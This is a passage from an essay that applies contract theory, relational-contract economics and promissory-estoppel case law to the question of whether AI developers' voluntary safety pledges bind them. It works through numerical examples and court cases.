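If a pause costs 10 and averts harm of only 4, the company could instead offer the body extra security work that costs 5 and is worth 5 to the public, in return for permission to release the model. Both sides would be better off than under the pause. Such renegotiation corrects a promise that has turned out badly, provided that someone in the negotiation represents the public. An assessor that hopes for more business from the developer might agree to a waiver that suits them both. If the promise is only a pledge on a blog, there is no negotiation, because the developer needs nobody's consent to change it.

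*Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control* (Bolton, 2014) reports a finding that borrowers and lenders renegotiate more than 90% of long-term corporate debt before it falls due, even though commercial lenders have lawyers and their own money at stake. Bolton and David Scharfstein showed that a company can make renegotiation harder by borrowing from many creditors, who are difficult to bring together. This discourages the company from defaulting just to get better terms, but it also makes an honest company in trouble harder to rescue. An AI developer could similarly divide the power to waive its safety pledge among several independent bodies, which would make the pledge harder to evade but also harder to correct if it had been a mistake.

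Parties might try to avoid this by agreeing in advance on how they will revise their terms. But Moore and Hart found in 1988 that the parties' freedom to replace the contract with a new one severely limits what this can achieve. Economists still disagreed in 2005 about whether parties can commit themselves not to renegotiate (Schmitz 2005). Some thought they usually can't, while others proposed changes to the law that would let them.

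### Control that moves when a signal arrives

Control need not stay with one party throughout. Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, considered an entrepreneur with no money and a wealthy investor. The investor wants only financial returns, while the entrepreneur also values private benefits, such as the satisfaction of pursuing a vision. Hart's *Financial Contracting* gives a numerical example of the conflict. Continuing a project is worth 100 to the entrepreneur personally, and closing it would save 200. The entrepreneur gets a tenth of the cash flow, so he would gain 20 from closing and lose 100. He therefore continues, which is the wrong decision because closing would save more than he would lose. The investor would rightly close the project, but would also close it if that saved only 80, which would be wrong because the entrepreneur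 would lose 100.

Since neither the investor nor the founder should be in charge in both cases, Aghion and Bolton propose a contract that gives each of them control in different events. A later comment on *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting* showed that their main result needs an additional condition, but real contracts broadly fit the result. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, whose findings Hart summarises, studied 213 venture capital investments in 119 companies. Often the investors could take control of the board or the votes if earnings or net worth fell below a set figure, without anyone having to show that the founder had broken a promise.

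A safety version would leave ordinary releases to management and pass the decision to a body without equity as soon as a model crossed T. This is better than a flat ban when tests are unreliable. If 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test flags 9 of those 10 but also 18 of the 90 harmless ones, a ban would stop all 27 flagged models. The body could review each of the 27 and release the 18 harmless ones.

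For this transfer of control to work, the signal has to be verifiable, such as a score on a named test, and has to arrive before the release. The company must put the rule in a document that management cannot amend, or management will raise the threshold T. The body needs staff who understand the results, access to the model, and legal power over the release, because if it could only advise, management would keep the residual control rights. The rule also has to state when control returns to management, or the developer will resist every trigger as if the loss of control were permanent.

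Even then, safety differs from venture capital because the investors Kaplan and Strömberg studied took control when a company did badly, whereas a model usually crosses a capability threshold because the company has done well. Hart suggested that venture contracts don't take control from founders who succeed because the prospect of losing it would lead founders to work less hard or manipulate the accounts to make a good result look bad. A developer could similarly test its model half-heartedly to keep the score below T. An outsider should therefore run the test, or at least be able to repeat it.

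Bolton recalls that in the first version of his model with Aghion, the founder and the investor disagreed about a project's prospects. The founder wanted to keep control where they disagreed most and would give it up where they disagreed less. On other economists' advice, they replaced the disagreement with private benefits. The discarded version may fit AI better, since developers and their critics often differ over how dangerous a model is, and not only over what they want. It implies a second problem, which is that a developer will most readily give up control over the decisions on which outsiders would have agreed with it anyway.

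### Whether clever mechanisms can replace the missing terms

Maskin and Tirole (1999) argued in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* that, contrary to the assumption so far, gaps in a contract often don't matter when the parties are fully rational. Parties who cannot foresee what will happen may still be able to forecast what they stand to gain or lose. They can write the contract in terms of those gains and losses and fill in the physical details later. However, it is hard to get everyone to report those details truthfully when a court cannot check them.

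Hart illustrates the solution with the coal mine. Suppose low-ash coal costs the mine 10, but its manager claims 16 to get a higher price. The power plant, which knows the true cost, challenges the claim, and the manager pays a large fine to a third party. She must then decide whether to supply the coal at 13. If she agrees, she reveals that she lied, because she would lose money at that price if her cost were really 16, and the plant receives her fine. If she refuses, the plant pays a fine for a false challenge. The manager can foresee all this, so she reports the true cost at the start and nobody pays a fine.

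One could design a similar trap for safety claims. Suppose a developer says its safeguards have a 0.1% chance of failing, and an assessor with the same data says 1%. The developer is then offered a contract that pays it 5.5 for promising to pay 1,000 if the safeguards fail. A developer that believes the 0.1% figure expects to pay 1 and accepts, while one that privately believes the 1% figure expects to pay 10 and refuses. This works only if the developer could pay, since one that a catastrophe would bankrupt might accept whatever it believed. The method also requires both sides to know the truth. Hart cites work showing that such mechanisms can fail if this shared knowledge is even slightly imperfect, and shared knowledge of a new model's dangers is poor.

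Renegotiation also undermines fines owed to a third party, because the two who signed the contract would rather cancel it and share the money. Maskin and Tirole replied that the fine could go to the other party and be random in size. A suitable lottery would hurt a payer who dislikes risk but be worth nothing to the recipient, who would then have no reason to provoke it. Hart and Moore answered in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model in which gaps in the contract do matter. Hart later said that this line of work requires the parties to be indifferent to risk, unable to use third parties, and always able to renegotiate. He admitted that he was not very comfortable with these assumptions.

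Hart's better argument is that people don't write such contracts. Eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole's paper, he knew of no example. Maskin and Tirole had expected to be called unrealistic and thought the criticism misplaced, since they were working out what rational parties could achieve, not recommending a form of contract. They wrote that if real contracts are simpler, economists need a theory of people who are less than fully rational, a view Hart came to share.

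The debate weakens the excuse that a developer cannot bind itself to more than a vague pledge because nobody can foresee the technology. Two parties who know what is at stake can agree on a procedure without foreseeing the details. But the procedures Maskin and Tirole proposed are too delicate for a dispute over catastrophic risk, so for safety pledges it still matters who holds the residual rights.

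### When a gap is better than a rule

Hart and Moore's next theory, from 2008, is that a contract acts as a reference point for what people consider fair. In their account, people don't resent what the contract fixed in advance, but they do resent the other side using its discretion ungenerously. They retaliate by doing a worse job without breaching the contract's terms, which Hart and Moore call shading.

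In Hart's example, a buyer values a product at 20. It will cost the seller 16 with probability π and otherwise 10, and neither knows which when they sign. A flexible contract lets the buyer choose a price between 10 and 16 later on. When the cost is 10 the buyer pays 10, and the seller, who could have had 16, feels cheated of 6. If shading costs the buyer half of that, he gains 10 − 3 = 7. When the cost is 16 he pays 16 and gains 4. A rigid contract fixes the price at 10. The buyer then gains the full 10 when the cost is low and nothing when it is high, because the seller won't sell at a loss. The rigid contract is better for him if

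10(1 − π) > 7(1 − π) + 4π,

which holds when π is below 3/7, or about 43%. Hart, Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder tested the idea on students. Shading cost the sellers money, so purely selfish ones would never have done it, but under flexible contracts many did. Under rigid contracts few did, and buyers who chose those contracts earned more.

Employees of an AI company can shade as well. A safety team that reads "adequate safeguards" strictly may feel cheated when management reads the words loosely, and may respond by doing only what its job descriptions require. A fixed rule gives the team less to resent, but it works well only when surprises are rare, and in AI they are common. A pledge that named a particular filter in 2023 might oblige a developer to keep paying for it after researchers had found something better. The pledge might also require too little, since the company could keep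 its promise by running the old filter and still release a model that a newer attack easily defeats.

Longer lists of conditions don't necessarily help. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2024), in *More is Less*, argue that a clause for one event reduces disputes if that event happens, but becomes a reference point that can hinder agreement in other situations. This is their explanation for why parties leave out events that they can easily foresee and describe. For example, a developer that had promised a fixed three-month pause for biological risks might find it hard to depart from three months when a cyber risk needed one month or ten.

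*Agreeing Now to Agree Later* (Hart and Moore 2004) treats a contract as a list of permitted outcomes. The parties rule out everything that isn't on the list and bargain later over which listed outcome to choose. A safety pledge on this pattern would rule out releasing a model above T without an assessor's signature, and would also rule out changing T once the developer had seen the model's results. New knowledge will seldom show that a developer should judge its own work or move the threshold after the test, but it will often change which safeguards are best. The sample pledge could therefore fix who decides and leave S open, as long as the developer doesn't get to fill in S by itself.

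## How promises hold without a court, and when they stop holding: relational contracts

Businesses often work with incomplete agreements and seldom ask a court to fill the gaps. For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), Macaulay interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. He warned that his sample might be biased, because nearly all the companies had plants in Wisconsin and many made machinery. One large packaging manufacturer had reviewed its orders from a few days in each of four years. Three-quarters of those from 1953 and about 60% of those from 1956 either weren't binding contracts or had no agreed terms. Buyers and sellers often sent each other forms with conflicting fine print on the back, and clerks filed them unread.

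In law, a buyer who orders 1,000 widgets and then backs out owes the seller its expenses and lost profit. But all ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked expected to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses such as scrapped steel. One agent told him, "One doesn't run to lawyers if he wants to stay in business." None of the purchasing agents or sales managers he questioned about lawsuits had been involved in a contract case that went through trial.

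Other pressures took the place of the courts. A salesman who had dealt with the same purchasing agent for 25 years would put pressure on his own factory rather than face that agent after a late delivery. Some buyers sent report cards to their suppliers' top managers. Purchasing agents gossiped about bad suppliers at trade meetings, and everyone wanted the next order. Economists call an understanding kept in this way a relational contract, which Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) define in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* as an informal agreement sustained by the value of the future relationship. Unlike a formal contract, it can depend on facts that the parties can observe but a court can't verify. Formal contracts often need such agreements too. A 1,700-page contract between General Motors and the United Auto Workers still had important gaps, which the two sides covered informally.

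Macaulay's explanation of why this worked is less encouraging for AI safety. Buyers could usually test whether a product was what they had ordered. A default was rarely disastrous, because they could insure against it or use a second supplier. Businessmen were more inclined to want a detailed, binding contract when a default could do great harm, or when the work was complex and would take years. Macaulay expected airlines to insist on one when they bought aircraft. A promise about dangerous AI models has the same features that made businessmen want such a contract.

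### When keeping a promise pays

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would make a company keep its promises if no court enforced them and its managers cared only about money. They assumed that news travels perfectly, so a company that cheats one customer on quality loses all its customers for high-quality goods. Under perfect competition the company would still cheat, because the price only just covers the cost of making a high-quality product and it therefore loses no profit when those sales disappear. To keep it honest, customers have to pay a premium, and the future premiums must be worth more to the company than the one-time gain from passing off a low-quality product as a high-quality one.

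The same reasoning applies to any promise that a company has to keep repeatedly. Let *K* be what the company earns each year while people trust it, and *B* what it earns each year once they don't. Let *g* be the one-time gain from breaking the promise. Finally, let *d* be the weight the company gives to next year's earnings, so that at *d* = 0.9 a dollar next year counts as 90 cents today. Keeping the promise for good is worth

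K + dK + d²K + … = K/(1 − d).

Breaking it brings in K + g this year and B every year after that, which is worth K + g + dB/(1 − d). Keeping the promise is at least as good when

g ≤ [d/(1 − d)] × (K − B).

The right-hand side is the present value of the trust the company would lose. Suppose trust is worth 2 a year, so that K − B = 2. At *d* = 0.9 the limit is 9 × 2 = 18, so the company keeps its promise if breaking it would gain 5, but not if it would gain 25. At *d* = 0.7 the limit falls to about 4.7, and the company breaks the same promise for a gain of 5. It does so because it now cares less about the future, not because it is less honest or the wording has changed.

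The limit of 18 is also the value of *L*, the loss from a known breach, which the first section compared with the cost of keeping a promise. If outsiders have only a one-in-four chance of ever finding out about a breach, the company's expected loss falls from 18 to 4.5.

Baker and colleagues show that a company's options after a breach matter as much as its earnings before it. Each partner in their models compares the relationship with the best fallback, such as trading on the open market. Even a mediocre fallback can make a better relationship impossible, because it leaves the partners too tempted to break their word. Jonathan Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) covers a wider range of cases. When two partners can pay each other, their promises can hold if their combined gain from continuing exceeds their combined temptation to break them, because the partner who gains more can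 pay the other to stay. Safety pledges usually lack such payments. The public might gain far more from a pause than the developer would lose, but it has no ready way to share that gain with the developer, so the developer weighs the temptation to break its pledge only against its own benefits from keeping it.

Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, show that when temptations change over time, two parties may sensibly begin by cooperating and plan to stop when a large enough temptation arrives. A company could therefore keep its word for ten years while the temptation is *g* = 5 without giving outsiders any evidence of what it would do at *g* = 25.

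They also allow for partial cooperation, in which the parties keep the full understanding when temptation is low and a weaker one when it is high. Suppose a company facing a temptation of 25 switches to a weaker promise, which earns it 1.5 a year in trust and would cost 10 to keep. At *d* = 0.9, the company will keep the new promise if doing so costs less than 9 × 1.5 = 13.5, so the weaker promise holds where the full one would have failed. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause but kept its existing safeguards, which looks like partial cooperation, although the company's explanations could also account for it.

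### Stakes, races and turnover

As AI becomes more profitable, a developer gains more by releasing a model it had promised to hold back. But growth can also make trust more valuable. Klein and Leffler point out that a growing company needs a smaller premium to stay honest, because it has more future sales to lose. If trust is worth 2 next year and 5% more each year after that, the limit at *d* = 0.9 is about 33, so the promise would hold against a temptation of 25. A booming market therefore doesn't necessarily break safety promises. They are most at risk when the gain from a breach comes all at once, for example because an early release would win a rival's customers for good, while trust brings in the same modest amount every year.

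Believing that the race will have an outright winner lowers *d*. Gibbons and Henderson include in the discount rate the chance that the relationship will end. If an executive gives next year a weight of 0.9, but also sees a 22% chance each year that one company will win outright and no longer need anybody's goodwill, the effective weight is 0.9 × 0.78, or about 0.7. This lowers the limit from 18 to 4.7.

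In Klein and Leffler's extreme case, everyone knows the last year in which a company will trade. Customers expect the company to cheat that year, so they won't pay for quality. The company then has no reason to be honest the year before, and the same argument applies to each earlier year until no trust is left. The argument needs a known final date, which AI developers don't have. Still, a company convinced that the next two years will decide everything has little reason to protect its reputation for the years after them. Many people who believe this also think that AI is very dangerous, and their fear may make them cautious regardless of reputation.

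Staff turnover has a similar effect, since an executive who plans to leave in two years will escape most of the consequences of a breach. Owning shares offsets this to the extent that the current share price reflects future profits that depend on trust. Turnover also breaks up the long personal relationships that helped keep the salesmen and purchasing agents in Macaulay's study to their word.

How much a developer would lose by damaging its reputation depends partly on what it owns. Klein and Leffler compare a company's brand to collateral, because spending on a logo or an expensive sign is wasted if customers stop trusting the name. Assets the company can resell don't serve this purpose. By that standard, data centres are poor collateral, since a developer that lost its reputation for safety could still use its chips or rent them out. Its standing among safety researchers is better collateral,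 because the developer couldn't sell it.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Marina Halac's *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) studies a relationship in which one side privately knows what it could get elsewhere. If that side also has the bargaining power, it wants to understate its alternatives so that the other side works hard for promised payments, and then withhold them. A developer that says its business depends on public trust may well be right, but it would have a reason to say so even if the claim were false.

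The table shows how far each change moves the limit. Unless the first column gives a different value, *d* is 0.9 and trust is worth 2 a year.

| Situation | Largest temptation the promise survives | At g = 5 | At g = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 18 | Holds | Fails |
| Belief in a decisive race lowers *d* to 0.7 | 4.7 | Fails | Fails |
| The value of trust grows by 5% a year | 33 | Holds | Holds |
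| Outsiders have a one-in-four chance of learning of a breach | 4.5 | Fails | Fails |
| The company can amend the promise and lose only 0.5 a year | 4.5 | Fails | Fails |

### Who can punish a developer

In Klein and Leffler's model, customers immediately punish a firm that cheats, and they lose nothing by doing so. The people around an AI developer must first learn of the breach and care about it, and then be able to bear what they would lose by responding.

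Employees are in the best position to punish a developer. They see things that outsiders don't, and the most skilled are hard to replace. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. But they were defending a chief executive, and they mounted no comparable revolt over the computing power that the safety team was promised but never received. Protests by Google's staff won the 2018 weapons pledge, but the company later dropped it.

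Employees who protest can also lose their jobs and shares, which is why Kahn's sources stayed anonymous. Resigning is a stronger protest, but it removes a critic from the company. If those who care most about safety leave first, the remaining staff are less likely to object to the next breach.

An AI developer's customers have weaker reasons to punish a broken promise than the buyers in Macaulay's study, who could withhold the next order when their own machine arrived late. The people endangered when a developer skips an assessment are seldom its customers, though customers might leave if they took the lapse as a sign that the company was careless with their data too. Investors care about a breach mainly when they expect it to reduce profits, and they may themselves be pressing for an early release.

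When a developer breaks a promise, legislators can respond by writing the promise into law, if they can agree on a bill. The threat of such a law may deter the industry as a whole more than it deters any single company, because the law would bind careful developers along with the one that broke its word. Klein and Leffler describe a similar problem among sellers whom customers can't tell apart, where one company's bad goods reduce everyone's sales and the company responsible bears only part of the loss.

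### The clarity problem

The calculation so far assumes that everyone knows what counts as keeping the promise. Gibbons and Henderson say this "may be a heroic assumption", especially at the start of a relationship. They distinguish credibility, whether others will believe a promise, from clarity, whether others will understand it. For example, the drug company Merck asked its researchers to behave "almost as if" they were academics, and it took many years to work out what this meant in practice. Each side also has to know how the other could break the promise or punish a breach, and what the other would gain or lose by doing so.

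Macaulay's study shows how a shared understanding can prevent disputes. When a buyer backed out of a deal, lawyers called it a breach of contract, but the businessmen called it cancelling an order and thought buyers had a right to do it within vague limits. Because sellers largely accepted this, a cancellation rarely led to a quarrel.

Anthropic and its critics did not share a view about amendments. From the beginning, the company had reserved the power to rewrite its policy, so it could see removing the pause as using that power. Readers who had taken the pause to be the whole point of the policy saw a broken promise. The two sides might have agreed completely on what the pause required and still disagreed about whether Anthropic had promised to keep it in the policy.

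Gibbons and Henderson suspect that the two problems do the most damage when they occur together. When one side does something unexpected, the other may be unable to tell whether it misunderstood the promise or is deliberately evading it. Punishing an honest misunderstanding can end a relationship both sides wanted to keep, while forgiving a deliberate evasion encourages another. When OpenAI restated its 20% pledge as a commitment to safety work across the company, some employees could have seen an evasion and others what management had meant all along.

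Breaking a vague promise is less risky, even in public, because the people who might punish the breach hesitate or disagree. A developer that wanted people to rely on its word could reduce this uncertainty by saying in advance which amendments it would regard as a breach. It could also list a few examples of conduct that would break the promise, before it has a model that gives it a reason to dispute them.

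### A test among Kenyan rose exporters

Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015), in *The value of relationships*, tested a model of reputation and relational contracts on Kenyan rose exports. Exporters supply some foreign buyers through long-running relationships, but they can also sell on a spot market, where prices fluctuate. *The Value of Relational Contracts*, a paper from the same research, describes a trade in which formal contracts are not available, so a buyer could not sue an exporter who promised it roses and sold them elsewhere.

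Macchiavello and Morjaria measured the value of these relationships by looking at what exporters gave up to keep their promises. When the spot price is high, an exporter who delivers to a regular buyer gives up the extra money it could have made on the spot market. The researchers reason that the relationship must be worth at least that much to the exporter. Suppose a farm has promised 10,000 stems at 10 cents each on a day when the spot market pays 15 cents. It gives up $500 by delivering, so the relationship must be worth at least $500 to it. This is only a minimum, because the farm might also have delivered if it had meant giving up $5,000.

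Violence after Kenya's disputed election of December 2007 created a natural experiment. Ksoll, Macchiavello and Morjaria found in *Electoral Violence and Supply Chain Disruptions in Kenya's Floriculture Industry* that the violence reduced exports mainly by keeping workers away from the farms. Exporters in the affected areas had too few roses for all their buyers and had to choose which orders to fill.

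Several results fit the theory. Macchiavello and Morjaria found that older relationships were more valuable, and that the value of a relationship limited how much the two sides traded, as one would expect if exporters can't credibly promise more than the relationship gives them reason to deliver. During the violence, however, the reliability of deliveries rose with the age of the relationship only up to a point and then fell.

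Reputation helps to explain why the exporters were most reliable with buyers who were neither new nor old. These buyers were still deciding how far to trust the exporter, so a delivery made in a crisis could impress them. A new relationship gave the exporter little to protect, while an old buyer had seen enough deliveries to forgive a missed one. Fear of losing valuable relationships can't explain this pattern alone, because the exporters would then have served their oldest buyers best. Mutual insurance, in which long-standing partners excuse each other's bad luck, can't either, because reliability would then have fallen steadily as relationships aged.

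The 2013 version of *The Value of Relationships* adds that exporters who were reliable during the violence tended to have longer-lasting and more valuable relationships afterwards. Buyers may have rewarded reliability, but well-run farms could also have been better at both delivering in a crisis and keeping customers. The industry's sales returned to their previous level by the next season, according to the American Economic Association.

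The Kenyan study is good evidence that people keep promises at real expense when no court can make them, but it is much weaker evidence about AI developers. A buyer soon knows whether the roses have arrived, and can take its business elsewhere if they haven't. The two sides also trade repeatedly, so the exporter has many chances to build or lose a reputation. A developer may only once or twice have to decide whether to hold back its best model, and most of the people it would endanger by breaking its word aren't customers who could leave. The study's estimates are also based on the sacrifices that exporters faced, so we can't infer from them whether a promise would survive a temptation many times larger.

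The peak in the middle may still be relevant to AI. It suggests that a developer still building its reputation has more reason to be scrupulous than one that people already trust, although the rose trade is very different from AI development.

### What breaking a pledge has cost

Defenders of voluntary pledges reply, with some justification, that developers suffer consequences for breaking them. OpenAI lost Jan Leike to Anthropic, legislators challenged OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic's rewrite damaged its standing with people who had defended the company because of its promise to pause.

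Reputation may work better than these cases suggest. Companies tend to break the promises whose breach would hurt them least, and when a company keeps a promise because breaking it would hurt too much, there is no breach to report. Anthropic may have kept its promise on third-level safeguards partly for this reason.

But the same argument weakens the evidence from the promises companies kept, which were probably the easier ones to keep. Neither the breaches so far nor the kept promises show what would happen if a developer stood to gain far more from a breach than it could lose in trust. Developers can also lose less trust by openly amending a promise instead of breaching it. If an amendment loses a company only a quarter of the trust that a breach would, the company will amend whenever it would give up more than 4.5 by keeping the promise, well below the threshold of 18 for a breach. A bond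 that the company forfeits if it breaks or weakens the promise would directly raise the amount it could stand to gain and still keep its word.

Reputation makes the sample pledge stronger than it would be as a blog post from an unknown company. The developer can still change the pledge on its own, but it loses trust if readers regard the change as a breach. Employees may notice if it releases a model without the assessor's confirmation. They can't make it wait, but they can refuse to work for it, and customers can leave. With the figures used here, the developer loses at most 18 from a breach, and much less if few people hear of it or if the company thinks the race is nearly over. That might be enough to deter a breach while its rivals are far behind, but probably not when one has just caught up.

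Macaulay's businessmen did go to court when they had no relationship left to protect. Their contract disputes that most often reached the appeal courts involved dealers whose franchises a manufacturer had cancelled. A former Plymouth dealer still had to pay rent on the showroom and owned tools that didn't fit other cars. With no new Plymouths to sell, the dealer had little reason to stay on good terms with the manufacturer and some chance of compensation from a court. Someone who has relied on an AI developer's safety pledge might one day have as little to lose by suing, but would lack the contract that the dealer had.

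## When courts enforce a promise that was never a contract: promissory estoppel

Under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, a court may enforce a promise even without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it. According to H2O's *Promissory estoppel*, a chapter in an open casebook, the legal scholar Samuel Williston coined the term in 1920 to name a group of decisions whose results nobody disputed, although they broke the rule that a binding promise requires something in exchange. Courts soon applied the doctrine to business, although some lawyers had expected it to cover only family and charitable gifts.

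### What section 90 requires

The standard statement of promissory estoppel is section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, published in 1981. Under the text in H2O's *Restatement (2d) 90 Promise Reasonably Inducing Action or Forbearance*, a promise is binding if the promisor should reasonably expect it to make someone act or hold back, the promise does so, and "injustice can be avoided only by enforcement of the promise". The court may limit the remedy "as justice requires". The 1932 version covered only reliance "of a definite and substantial character" and did not mention reliance by third persons or limits on the remedy.

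A Restatement becomes law only where courts adopt it. The California Supreme Court applied section 90 in 1958, when it held a paving company to a bid that a building contractor had relied on. California courts now require a clear and unambiguous promise, reasonable and foreseeable reliance, and a resulting injury. Vondran Legal's *California promissory estoppel law* adds, from the state's cases, that the plaintiff must show that injustice would result if the promise were not enforced, that damages must not be speculative, and that there is no right to a jury.

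The power to limit the remedy matters because courts can measure a loss in two ways. Suppose a company promises a consultant $100,000 for a project and withdraws after she has spent $30,000 preparing for it. Finishing would have cost her another $20,000. Reliance damages return the $30,000 she spent. Expectation damages put her where she would have been if the company had kept its word, so she receives $80,000, which is the promised $100,000 minus the $20,000 she no longer has to spend. A court that limits the remedy will usually award reliance damages.

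### A pension and a secret

Anna Feinberg joined a drug manufacturer in St. Louis in 1910, aged 17, and became its office manager. In December 1947, the board resolved that she could retire whenever she liked on $200 a month for life, and two directors went to her apartment the same day to tell her. She worked another eighteen months, then retired. By 1956, one of the directors who had visited her was president. The company's accountants and lawyer told him there was no need to pay her, and when he sent a cheque for $100 instead, she refused it and sued.

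In *Feinberg v. Pfeiffer* (1959), the Missouri Court of Appeals agreed with the company that Feinberg's decades of past service could not count as something given in exchange for its promise of a pension. The eighteen months she worked after the promise didn't count either, because the company's resolution had not required them and she admitted she would have stayed anyway. But she also testified that she would not have retired without the pension. The court enforced the promise because she had relied on it in giving up a well-paid job while in good health.

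Dan Cohen's case is closer to a safety pledge because the promise concerned conduct rather than money. Shortly before Minnesota's 1982 election for governor, Cohen, an associate of one candidate, gave reporters from two newspapers court records about the opposing candidate's running mate. In return, the reporters promised not to name Cohen as their source. Their editors decided the source was as newsworthy as the records and named him anyway. He lost his job the day the stories appeared.

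The Minnesota Supreme Court first ruled that there was no contract, because nobody had been thinking in terms of a legally binding one. But in *Cohen v. Cowles Media Co* (1992), it upheld damages of $200,000 under promissory estoppel. The reporters had made a clear promise and meant Cohen to rely on it, and he had done so to his detriment. The remaining question was whether the promise had to be enforced to prevent injustice, which the court treated as a policy decision for judges. It gave great weight to the newspapers' own standards. Their editors had testified that protecting sources was extremely important and that they had never broken such a promise before or since. The court also saw no compelling need to break this one, because the newspapers could have described Cohen as someone close to the rival campaign.

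An AI developer that has told the public how seriously it takes its commitments would face the same kind of evidence. But it might have a better excuse than the editors if it could show that keeping its promise would have left the field to a more reckless competitor.

### Assurances to two towns

Companies' assurances to whole communities have been much harder to enforce. In 1977, rumours spread that United States Steel would close its two old mills in Youngstown, Ohio. Managers left messages for the workers on an internal telephone line. In the first, they denied any immediate plan to close the mills, but said the mills' future was "absolutely dependent upon their being profit-makers". The workers accepted merged jobs and an unpopular shift pattern that saved energy. Productivity rose, and managers congratulated them on making the mills profitable. The company later announced that it would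 close the mills, which then employed 3,500 people. One worker bought a house in November 1979 and heard the news on the car radio while driving home from the bank.

The trial judge gave three reasons for rejecting the workers' claim. Nobody had definitely promised to keep the mills open if they made a profit, the statements came from employees and public relations staff instead of company officers, and the mills had not become profitable. In *Local 1330, United Steel Workers of America v. United States Steel Corporation* (1980), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and nearby states, upheld the decision for the third reason. Local managers had set targets by comparing revenue with the direct costs of making steel. By this kind of measure, the mills were expected to earn about $32 million in 1980. After depreciation, administration and other costs, the company projected a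 loss of about $9 million. The court thought the workers could not reasonably have expected the company to use the looser measure when deciding whether to keep the mills open.

The trial judge had said that if "profit" had been a term in a written contract, he might have had to choose between the two meanings. Because the promises were oral and ambiguous, he accepted the company's meaning, which was reasonable and showed no bad faith. A published safety policy is at least in writing, and a board has often approved it. But a developer that promises "adequate safeguards" could also ask a court to accept its own reasonable meaning, and a researcher's enthusiastic blog post about the policy would probably count for as little as the telephone messages did.

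In 1984 and 1988, Ypsilanti Township in Michigan granted General Motors twelve-year tax cuts of 50% on new equipment at its Willow Run plant. At the 1988 hearing, the plant manager said that the investment and "favorable market demand" would allow the plant to "continue production and maintain continuous employment for our employees". Three years later, General Motors announced that it would move production of the plant's models to Texas. The trial judge found that the company had made a promise and ordered it to keep making those models at Willow Run.

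In *Ypsilanti Township v. General Motors Corp* (1993), the Michigan Court of Appeals reversed the order. The judges reasoned that any company asking for a tax cut will talk about jobs, and that the statute required applicants to certify that their projects were likely to create or preserve them. They dismissed the manager's statement as "hyperbole" and said that even if it had been a promise, relying on it would have been unreasonable. Residents and a county official had complained at the hearing that General Motors was not committing itself to anything. Nobody on the township board had contradicted them, and the board had then approved the tax cut without conditions. The plant closed that September.

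This second reason is awkward for critics of safety pledges, because their warnings that a developer's policy binds nobody may help the developer show, years later, that no reasonable person would have relied on it.

### Pacific Bell's promise to keep its promise

The steelworkers and the township had not been told how long the assurances would last. In 1986 Pacific Bell, a California telephone company, told its managers when its policy could end. If their jobs disappeared, the company would retrain them and find them other management jobs, and it would maintain this policy "so long as" there was no change that would "materially affect Pacific Bell's business plan achievement". The company assured them in an accompanying explanation that the condition was not an "easy out" and referred to a serious financial situation.

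In January 1990, the chief executive warned the managers that the policy might not survive. In October 1991, the company announced that it would end the policy on 1 April 1992 to give the business more flexibility. Sixty former managers sued, although all but eight had signed away their claims. Pacific Bell chose not to argue that the serious financial situation had arisen, but argued that it could end the policy anyway.

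The eight sued for breach of contract, so their case didn't depend on promissory estoppel. In California, a job security policy can become part of an employment contract when employees accept it by continuing to work, and both sides agreed that this one had. What they disputed was how it could end. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court decided by four votes to three that an employer may end such a policy on its own if

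1. the policy is of indefinite duration,
2. it has been in force for a reasonable time,
3. the employer gives reasonable notice, and
4. the change doesn't interfere with vested benefits, such as pension rights that employees have already earned.

Pacific Bell had kept the policy for six years and given more than five months' notice. The majority held that job security was not a vested benefit. The employees didn't need to receive anything new in exchange, and they had accepted the replacement policy by staying at work.

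The first condition caused the most trouble, because "so long as" looks like a limit on when the company could withdraw. According to the majority, a future event sets a contract's duration only if people can determine whether it has happened. The end of a war would qualify, but the majority found that a material change to a business plan did not, so it treated the policy as if it had no stated end. Chief Justice Ronald George, dissenting, pointed out that Pacific Bell had never called the condition unmeasurable. On the majority's reasoning, he wrote, a promise would be "only as good as the employer's desire to keep the promise". When the case returned to the federal courts, the Ninth Circuit applied the majority's answer in the company's favour in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell*.

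The managers had also argued that a promise the company could cancel at will was not a real promise. The majority agreed that this would be true if the right to cancel were completely unrestricted, but thought that requirements of fairness and reasonable notice were enough to make the promise real. Pacific Bell had to follow the policy while it was in force. A developer that calls its safety policy a "living document" could therefore be bound by the current version, at least towards its employees, and still be free to replace it.

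Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months, which a court might well accept as a reasonable time. The company would have more trouble showing adequate notice, because its amendment rule requires no advance announcement. But an employee would first have to prove that the policy was part of the employment contract, which Pacific Bell conceded and Anthropic surely would not. Even then, the employee's best argument would be for a few more months under the old policy, not for keeping it permanently.

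The sample pledge has one advantage over Pacific Bell's policy, because an assessor's signature is the kind of ascertainable event the majority wanted. But the signature only determines when the developer may release a particular model. The pledge has no fixed duration, so the developer could argue that it may withdraw the pledge after a reasonable time. A fixed end date would close this gap. Even under *Asmus*, an employer cannot end some policies early. In 2010, a California appeals court let insurance agents go to trial over the loss of lower sales quotas for senior agents, because the employer's policy might have had a definite duration (*California Court Rules Employer Had No Right to Eliminate Reduced Sales Quotas*).

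Employees elsewhere may have stronger rights. In 1999, Arizona's highest court held that an employer could not change a handbook policy that had become part of a contract unless the employees agreed and received something new in return. The employer in that case had expressly reserved the right to amend the handbook. The California majority rejected this decision as the minority view among American courts.

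### How often such claims succeed

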